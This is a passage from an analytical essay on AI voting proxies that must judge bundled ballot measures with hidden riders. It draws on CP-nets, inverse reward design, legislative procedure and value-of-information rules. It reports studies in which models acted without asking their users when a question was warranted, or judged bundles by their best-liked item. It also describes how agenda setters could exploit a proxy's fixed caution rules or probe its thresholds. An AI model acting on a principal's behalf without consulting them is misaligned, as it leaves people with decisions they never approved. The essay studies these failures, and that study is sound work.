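Valuing each provision separately can mislead a proxy when the provisions depend on each other. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that Ana's measure funds the buses and raises fares to pay for them. The funding alone would buy only a slightly better service, and the fare rise alone would make her pay more for the same buses.

| Outcome | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|
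| Neither passes | 0 |
| Bus funding only | +1 |
| Fare rise only | −3 |
| Both pass | +6 |

A proxy that adds the separate values gets 1 − 3 = −2 and votes no, though the package is worth +6 to Ana. Even a crude proxy that judged the whole measure by its main topic would have voted yes. The error could leave her 6 points worse off, three times the loss from passing the package with the land sale.

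The proxy has to check whether one provision depends on the other, and whether Ana's view of one depends on whether the other passes. It can answer only the first question from the ballot text. For the second, it needs evidence from Ana, such as a remark that she would happily pay more for a bus every ten minutes.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records such links. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe it as a graph of which preferences depend on which, all else being equal. Each issue has a table of preferred choices, and an arrow points to the issue from every other issue that can change those choices. In the fare example, an arrow points from bus funding to the fare rise.

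| Issue | Condition | Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Bus funding | Always | Fund the buses |
| Fare rise | If the buses get funding | Raise fares |
| Fare rise | If they don't | Keep fares as they are |

The proxy can use this network without knowing any point values. Starting from the status quo, funding the buses is an improvement whatever happens to fares. Once the buses are funded, raising fares is another improvement. Doing both must therefore be better than doing neither, so the proxy votes yes.

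The proxy can't use the same method to decide on the package with the land sale, even if it learns that Ana opposes the sale. Funding the buses is an improvement and selling the land is a loss, but the network doesn't record whether the improvement outweighs the loss. *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets* (2014) notes that CP-nets leave some outcomes incomparable. Here, the package and the status quo are incomparable, and they are the only two options on the ballot.

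The proxy can't complete the table until it learns her view. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) explains that classical CP-nets don't allow indifference, so a designer would have to add separate ways to record "doesn't care" and "unknown". A proxy that needs numerical values can use a model like the one in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), which assigns values to groups of interacting features and tracks which values are still possible. The proxy could then record +6 for bus funding and the fare rise together.

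Language models can look for links between the parts of a package if the prompt tells them to. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) used models as proxies for students choosing between bundles of courses. The prompt told the model to list the courses in each bundle and the student's matching preferences, then consider which courses complemented or replaced one another before choosing. A language model also simulated the students, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

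Without such guidance, models may judge a bundle by its best-liked item. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When neither bundle was better item by item, the ranking wasn't enough to determine the answer, but the models almost always chose the bundle with the best-liked item, even when it had only 1 item and the other had 20. Few responses mentioned the assumption that the best-liked item outweighed the rest. A proxy that compared packages this way could list the land sale correctly and then vote based only on the buses. It would be safer to have the model fill in the table and ordinary software do the arithmetic.

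### Treating silence as uncertainty

Marking the land as unknown has a formal basis in inverse reward design, the 2017 method behind the earlier example of the robot and the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write objectives that lead to good behavior in the places she has in mind. If *w* is the list of what each feature is truly worth to her, the probability that she writes a given objective is proportional to

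exp(β *w* · φ).

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives, and φ lists how much of each feature the robot would meet, on average, if it followed that objective in those places. If the places contain no lava, the entry for lava in φ is zero, and multiplying it by any value still gives zero. The designer is therefore equally likely to write the objective whether lava is harmless or deadly, so the objective gives the robot no evidence about lava.

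Ana's support for the buses works the same way. She would have expressed it whether the land sale was worth +8 or −8 to her, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible values. The exception is when people who want buses also tend to share a view on public land, but the proxy would have to justify that claim separately.

A range doesn't change the vote by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximizes its average reward ignores the uncertainty around that average. If the average value of the land is zero, Ana's proxy again scores the package at 6 + 0 = +6. The researchers' robot instead judged each route by the worst values it considered plausible. This requires a reference point, because a reward is good or bad only compared with something else, and the results varied with the reference point they chose. On a ballot, the status quo is a natural choice.

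The caution that keeps the robot away from lava would also keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold. A cautious proxy would likewise reject some riders that Ana would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

One of their experiments also shows how a system can fail to recognize something new. All their methods did much worse when software first classified each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, partly because the software had no category for lava and could mistake some of it for the target. Similarly, a proxy that sorts every provision into a fixed list of topics could file the land sale under "transport funding" and treat Ana's support for buses as evidence of her view on the sale.

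Later work extended the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let designers write a separate objective for each environment and combined these as separate pieces of evidence, which made the designers' work easier and the results better. A proxy could likewise treat each of Ana's past ballots as separate evidence, informative only about the matters at stake in it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) kept the designer's written objective as a simple weighted sum but allowed the designer's true values to take a more complicated form. That matters for a case like the fare rise, where a sum of separate values gives the wrong answer. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version that asks the user about the situations where the system is most uncertain.

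Ana may not know what she wants yet, although all these methods assume that the person knows and the machine has to find out. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the term "specification uncertainty" for people's doubt about their own preferences when they have had almost no time to work them out. If the proxy asked Ana about the land without explaining the sale, it might need to put a wide range on her answer too.

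### Procedures that grant separate votes

The proxy has only one vote on the whole package, however well it takes the package apart, so it can't vote for the buses alone. Some legislatures let their members ask for separate votes on each part.

The US House of Representatives has a procedure called division of the question, which *A Brief History on the Division of the Question* traces to the rules of the Second Continental Congress in 1776. The House adopted its own version in 1789. Thomas Jefferson wrote in his manual of procedure, quoted in *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 5*, that a division needed the consent of the whole House, because someone had to decide how many propositions a question contained. But under the House rule, any member can demand a division.

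The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*, in the edition for the Congress that began in 2011, says a question can be divided only if it contains at least two propositions that are distinct in both grammar and substance, so that if members reject one, another still makes sense. In deciding this, the chair doesn't consider whether the propositions are good ideas. The House has voted separately on the articles of an impeachment resolution. But members can't divide a resolution that adjourns the House and lets it receive veto messages while adjourned, because the second part would be meaningless alone.

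The rule covers many resolutions and amendments but not bills. A member could demand a separate vote on a land sale in an amendment the rule covers, but not on the same sale in a bus bill. Members also can't divide material that a resolution only refers to, such as a set of rules printed elsewhere. A cross-reference can therefore hide a provision from a careless proxy and prevent a separate vote on it.

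The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to Senate and House Rules 319* would allow a division in the state Senate only if each part could stand alone without being rewritten, whereas the US House permits some rewording. Wording would therefore matter even more under the North Dakota rule, because a drafter could try to keep the land sale from being split off by putting it in the same sentence as the bus funding.

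The European Parliament calls its procedure split voting. Under the rules of the European Parliament (2025), a political group or enough members may request separate votes on parts of a text that have distinct meanings. They normally have to ask by the evening before the vote, and the Parliament's president decides on the request. In 2016 one member proposed banning split votes on compromise amendments, according to Parltrack's *2 Amendments of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2016/2114(REG)* (2016), but the 2025 rule contains no such ban.

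The European Parliament (2025) votes on amendments to a proposed law first and then on the proposal as a whole. The final vote is useful when provisions depend on each other. If separate votes removed the bus funding but kept the fare rise, members who wanted both could still reject what was left, which would leave Ana at 0 instead of −3.

Separate votes take time, and AI could make it much easier to find parts worth voting on separately. Under an older European Parliament rule (2009), if members submitted more than 50 amendments and requests for separate votes on a report, the president could ask the responsible committee to consider them first. A committee that does this gains some of the agenda setter's power, because it can influence which provisions get a separate vote.

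## When should the proxy vote, abstain or ask, and how can its caution be exploited?

After taking the package apart, Ana's proxy values the buses at +6 for her and has no evidence about the land. It can then vote on its best estimate, deduct a penalty for the unknown provision, reject any package that contains one, abstain, or ask her.

A rule that protects Ana from the land sale may also keep her proxy from supporting packages she would want. Suppose a second measure pairs the same bus funding with renaming the central bus station. She has never mentioned the station's name either. The change would annoy her slightly, taking away 1 point, so this package is worth 6 − 1 = +5 to her.

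### Five rules, two packages

The table shows what Ana gets under each rule if her vote decides the result.

| Rule | Buses and land sale | Buses and station name |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on an estimate that scores unknowns at zero | −2 | +5 |
| Deduct 3 points for each unaddressed provision | −2 | +5 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain | −2 or 0 | +5 or 0 |
| Ask | 0, less the cost of the question | +5, less the cost of the question |

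Abstaining leaves the decision to the other voters. Without her vote, the measure fails if they are evenly split and passes if the yes side is one vote ahead.

No fixed deduction gets both packages right. With a deduction of 3 points the proxy accepts both, and with 7 it rejects both. An estimate that accounts for the selection effect and for how much each provision could plausibly matter does separate them. A new station name could hardly be worth −6 to anyone, so the proxy can vote yes however likely the drafter is to attach harmful provisions. The land sale could be worth −8, so the proxy should vote no if agenda setters attach harmful provisions more than seven times as often as helpful ones. It would then also reject the occasional sale that Ana would have liked, which it can avoid only by asking her.

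### What an answer is worth

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when an AI agent should ask its user a question. The agent works out how well its best decision would turn out on average if it knew the answer, and subtracts how well its best decision would turn out now. It asks the question if the difference is larger than the burden of answering it.

Suppose again that the land sale is equally likely to be worth +8 or −8. If the proxy votes yes without asking, Ana gets 6 points on average. If it asks first, it votes yes when the sale is good for her, which gives her 14, and no when it is bad, which gives her 0. The average is 7, so the answer is worth 1 point.

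The answer's worth changes with how often agenda setters attach helpful provisions.

| Helpful provisions attached, relative to harmful ones | Best vote without asking | Its average worth | Average worth if the proxy asks | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | Yes | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| A quarter as often | Yes | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| A seventh as often | Either | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| A tenth as often | No | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
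| Never | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer helps only if it changes the vote. When the proxy leans toward yes, an answer saves Ana 2 points if the sale is harmful, which happens more often as harmful riders become more common. When the proxy leans toward no, an answer gains her 14 points if the sale is good, which is rare. If *p* is the probability that the sale is good for her, the expected gain from an answer is the smaller of 14*p* and 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/8, where the proxy is undecided.

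Asking the principal about the station name gains nothing, even if the proxy doesn't know whether the change is worth +1 or −1 to her, because it will vote yes after either answer.

These figures assume that Ana answers correctly, but she may never have thought about the land. If her answer is right 85 percent of the time and the sale is equally likely to be good or bad, her answer is worth nothing. Even if she says the sale is bad, there is a 15 percent chance that it is good, and the package averages 0.15 × 14 − 0.85 × 2 = +0.4, so the proxy should vote yes anyway. At the tipping point, the same answer is worth about 1.2 points. A proxy that asks should therefore explain the sale, especially when the proxy already leans heavily one way.

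The calculation also needs an honest estimate of *p*. If the proxy confidently guesses from Ana's other views that she would like the sale, it will see little point in asking her.

### What a question costs

If Ana loses 0.5 points by reading about the land and answering, the proxy should ask in every row of the table except the last. If she loses 1.5, the proxy should ask only when helpful provisions are attached between about 12 and 33 percent as often as harmful ones.

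The rule treats Ana's vote as decisive, although it may have only one chance in 10,000 of changing the result. Multiplying by that chance would shrink a gain of 1.75 to 0.000175, too little to justify reading any question, but it would also imply that Ana shouldn't bother to vote at all. It makes more sense to judge the rule by what happens when everyone with the same proxy follows it. In the earlier example, a shared model cast 26 mistaken votes and passed a package that only 35 of 100 voters wanted. If all 40 of its users had been asked and had answered correctly, the package would have failed.

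Attention is still scarce, and researchers have begun to measure how much of it AI agents use. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was unnecessary. Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the attention used by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions.

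A rule adapted from one by Dong and colleagues did less well in this test, taking slightly more attention than unlimited asking and earning a slightly lower reward. In Dong and colleagues' own experiments, the original rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The formula may be sound, but it relies on a language model's probability estimates, which may be poor.

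A proxy can avoid some questions because the answer is already in the principal's records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information, ask a person, or do both. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Ana's old messages reveal her view of the land, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 17 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that her messages don't contain the answer. In the model, an agent can also send its question early, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. A proxy could do the same in the weeks before the vote.

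### Do models ask when they should?

A model may not ask even when a question would be worthwhile. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. Each model saw an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 of the scenarios, the models also had to carry out the task with simulated tools.

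Every model asked the user less often when it acted than when it judged a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of its judgments but in only 4.2 percent of the tasks it carried out. The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways. For instance, when the models acted, they didn't see the proposed action and nothing mentioned permission. A voting proxy does see the text it is voting on, so its drop might be smaller. But if a designer only asks the model whether it would check with Ana about the land sale, it may say yes and then vote without asking her.

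Agreement with people's judgments was a poor guide too. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed most often with the three students who labeled the scenarios, yet it acted equally often in both versions of each of 12 scenario pairs that differed in what was at stake. A proxy with this fault would treat the land sale and the station name alike. Pochampally also found that posing the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points.

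Models did much better with a written rule. Three of them applied explicit policies with 97.3 to 100 percent accuracy. Ana's proxy should therefore have an instruction such as "ask about any provision without evidence that could cost her more than the buses are worth", though it would still have to estimate what a provision could cost. None of the scenarios involved voting, and only 12 were designed so that the decision depended on a missing fact, as it does for Ana's proxy.

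*Habermolt* (2026) describes a working system whose agents take part in online deliberations for their users. When acting on their own, the agents join only deliberations for which they judge their memory of the user sufficient. A voting proxy would have to make this check for each provision. If it checked only the measure's topic, years of the user's remarks about buses would seem sufficient for voting on a bus measure, even if none of them concerned its rider.

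Schneier and Sanders, in the AI Frontiers excerpt, would let each principal decide how often the proxy consults her. This accommodates differences in patience, but it relies on people knowing how well the proxy predicts their views. Ellis and Huang's participants were poor judges of which agent predicted them better. Ana might turn off the questions because she overestimates how well her proxy predicts her views.

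### Rejection and killer amendments

Someone who wants the bus measure to fail can exploit proxies that reject any package containing a provision their principals haven't addressed. Suppose 70 of 100 voters support the buses, and 40 voters, including 28 of the supporters, use such proxies. An opponent gets the station's new name added to the measure. All 70 supporters would still prefer the package to the status quo, but 28 of their proxies now vote no, and the measure fails, 42 to 58.

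A provision added to a measure in order to make its supporters vote against it is called a killer amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out the conditions for one to work. A majority must prefer the original bill to the status quo, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer the status quo to the amended bill. Three legislators with these rankings meet all the conditions:

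| Legislator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Original bill, status quo, amended bill |
| 2 | Amended bill, original bill, status quo |
| 3 | Status quo, amended bill, original bill |

Legislator 3 proposes the amendment, and legislator 2 helps pass it. Legislators 1 and 3 then vote down the amended bill, which leaves legislator 2 with their worst outcome. Legislator 2 could have prevented this by voting against the amendment, even though they liked it.

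Successful killer amendments seem to be rare, perhaps because legislators anticipate them. In *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 alleged cases from two Congresses in the 1990s and could not attribute any bill's defeat to one. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004. Of 134 measures defeated on final passage, 26 had earlier been amended by a recorded vote, and at most five of those looked like true cases.

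The best-known case is from 1956, when the House voted 225 to 192 to deny school construction money to states that defied the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings, then defeated the amended bill, 194 to 224. Scholars have disagreed about whether the original bill had a majority, but party leaders' private vote counts, discovered later, suggest that it did. Finocchiaro and Jenkins explain such cases by legislators' fear of their constituents. A member who supported desegregation could hardly explain to voters at home that a vote against the amendment was a tactic to save the bill. They also note that their data omit any bill that leaders never brought to a vote because someone threatened to amend it.

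This record is less reassuring for proxies that reject automatically. In Congress, an opponent needs an issue that divides the bill's supporters, and the supporters can vote the amendment down. Against these proxies, an opponent can use any provision that their principals have never mentioned, and the proxies see a ballot measure only when it is too late to remove the provision. The buses are protected because opponents rarely get to write the measure they oppose. Supporters draft a citizens' initiative, but when a council or legislature writes the measure, an opponent on the drafting committee may be able to add such a provision.

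### Penalties and abstention

A fixed penalty limits how many riders a package can include but not how much harm they do. If Ana's proxy deducts 3 points for each unaddressed provision, the bus measure can include one rider, since a second would bring its score to zero. The agenda setter's best response is to write a single rider that does as much as possible, such as permission to sell any public property at any price. The penalty could also defeat an honest bus measure with ordinary clauses on contracts and timetables that Ana has never discussed, and an opponent could defeat the buses by adding two harmless provisions.

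Basing the deduction on the worst each provision could plausibly do would prevent most of this. But the agenda setter would then have a reason to make the rider look smaller than it is, for example by defining one of its terms 30 pages later.

The effect of abstaining depends on how the votes are counted. In the station example, suppose the 40 proxies abstain instead of voting no. If the measure needs a majority of the votes cast, it passes 42 to 18. If it needs a majority of everyone entitled to vote, as some changes to company charters do, it fails, because 42 of 100 is not a majority.

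When only votes cast count, an agenda setter can add an obscure provision to a measure to make opponents' proxies abstain. Suppose a measure would cut bus services. Forty voters who like the buses use proxies that abstain whenever a measure includes a provision their principals haven't addressed. The other 60 voters favor the cuts by 32 to 28. The cuts alone would fail, 32 to 68, because the proxies know that their principals oppose them. If the agenda setter adds a provision renaming a station, which the 40 principals have never mentioned, their proxies abstain and the measure passes 32 to 28.

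A proxy can avoid this by abstaining only when the unaddressed provision could change its vote. Someone who loses 6 points from the cuts would vote no whatever the station is called. But that test wouldn't help Ana with the land sale, which could change her vote. The New York Stock Exchange makes brokers abstain on non-routine items when they have no instructions, and its rule has the same weakness when only the votes cast are counted.

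### Exhausting the principal or steering her answer

If Ana's proxy may ask her three questions, an agenda setter can add 20 provisions she hasn't addressed and put the land sale among them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had used up its questions continued the task without asking. A voting proxy that did this would again have to guess what Ana wants. If it rejected the package instead, it would again be vulnerable to killer amendments.

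The proxy could ask about all 20 provisions in one question, but a question with several parts is harder to answer. If it can ask only a few questions, it does better to ask about the provisions that could matter most. This helps catch a large rider hidden among trivial provisions, but it works less well if the agenda setter spreads the harm across several provisions.

Suppose the buses come with two unaddressed provisions, each equally likely to be worth +4 or −4 to Ana. Even if the proxy asks about one and she dislikes it, the package is still worth 6 − 4 = +2 on average, so the proxy votes yes either way. Asking about only one provision therefore has no value. But one time in four both are bad, and the package is worth −2. Asking about both would let the proxy vote no in that case, a gain of 0.5 points on average. The procedure in *Value of Information* evaluates only one question at a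 time, so it would never ask here. The proxy would have to value questions in groups, much as it has to judge provisions in groups when it takes the package apart.

Many questions also tire people. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who saw the same contest higher or lower on the ballot, depending on how many local contests came before it. Those who had already made more decisions abstained more and voted for the status quo more often. They estimate that 6 percent of the propositions in their data failed only because of this fatigue. If Ana reacts to her proxy's questions in the same way, a long list makes her more likely to reject the land sale, but also the buses. Padding a ballot with minor provisions might therefore help someone who wants everything to fail more than someone who wants a rider to pass.

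Whoever writes the ballot text can also influence her answer if the proxy copies the wording. "May the city sell surplus land to pay for buses?" and "May the city sell the park by the river?" could describe the same provision. The proxy should describe the change in its own words, including what the land is used for now and who may buy it. It should also ask whether she would accept the sale to get the buses. If it asks only whether she likes the sale, she will say no to the −4 rider as well as the −8 one, and the proxy may reject a package she would want.

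The question also needs to have a clear answer. When Pochampally replied to the models' questions with a fixed approval, 117 of 120 simple requests for permission led to the action. Questions that mixed permission with a request for information led to it only 75 percent of the time. If the proxy asks Ana, "Shall I vote yes, or would you like to know more about the sale?", it can't tell from a plain yes which one she wants.

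### Making the proxy harder to exploit

An agenda setter can plan around a rule that always gives the same result. Random checks make this harder. Suppose each proxy independently asks its principal about a random half of all packages that contain an unaddressed provision, however confident it is. In the example where 26 mistaken votes bring a package to 61 votes, the package falls short of a majority if the checks correct at least 11 of those mistakes. The chance of this is about 84 percent, but it falls to less than 1 percent if each proxy checks only one package in five.

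The objection to frequent checks is that they waste attention, since principals would get as many questions about station names as about land sales. Pooling the answers would reduce the waste. The company that runs the 40 proxies could first ask eight of the principals, chosen at random, and ask the other 32 only if at least three of the eight rejected the package. With 26 opponents among the 40, the chance that the other 32 would be asked is almost 99 percent. But the company would have to compare its customers' political views, and many of them might not want that.

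Designers could also keep secret how much doubt makes a proxy ask or vote no, but such secrets tend not to last. The advisory firm ISS scores companies' plans to pay people in shares, partly by comparing each plan's cost with a cap that it calculates by a proprietary method. Yet Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The ISS Equity Plan Scorecard* (2018) reported that a plan typically earned full points on cost if its cost was at or below about 65 percent of the cap. Companies can also pay for help in meeting the standard. ISS-Corporate's *Compensation Solutions* advertises modeling with the ISS scorecard and analysis of alternative share requests. Anyone with a copy of an AI proxy could find its threshold more easily by testing riders on it. Secrecy also prevents Ana from checking whether the threshold suits her.

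The opposite approach is to publish the proxy's reasons. If Ana's proxy stated before the vote that it supported the package because of the buses and had no evidence about the land, she or a local journalist could notice the gap in time to correct it. But published reasons also help drafters. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ISS Calls It Dilution. It Isn’t* (2026) explains that when a company puts share plans for employees and directors on the same ballot, ISS adds the directors' shares to the cost of the employees' plan. A company that knows this could put the plans to a vote at separate meetings, where each might score better.

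Publishing Ana's own reasons would also reveal her political views. The proxy could share those reasons only with her and publish just its general rules, so that outsiders could criticize the rules without learning what she thinks. An agenda setter could still read the rules and look for a rider that satisfies them.
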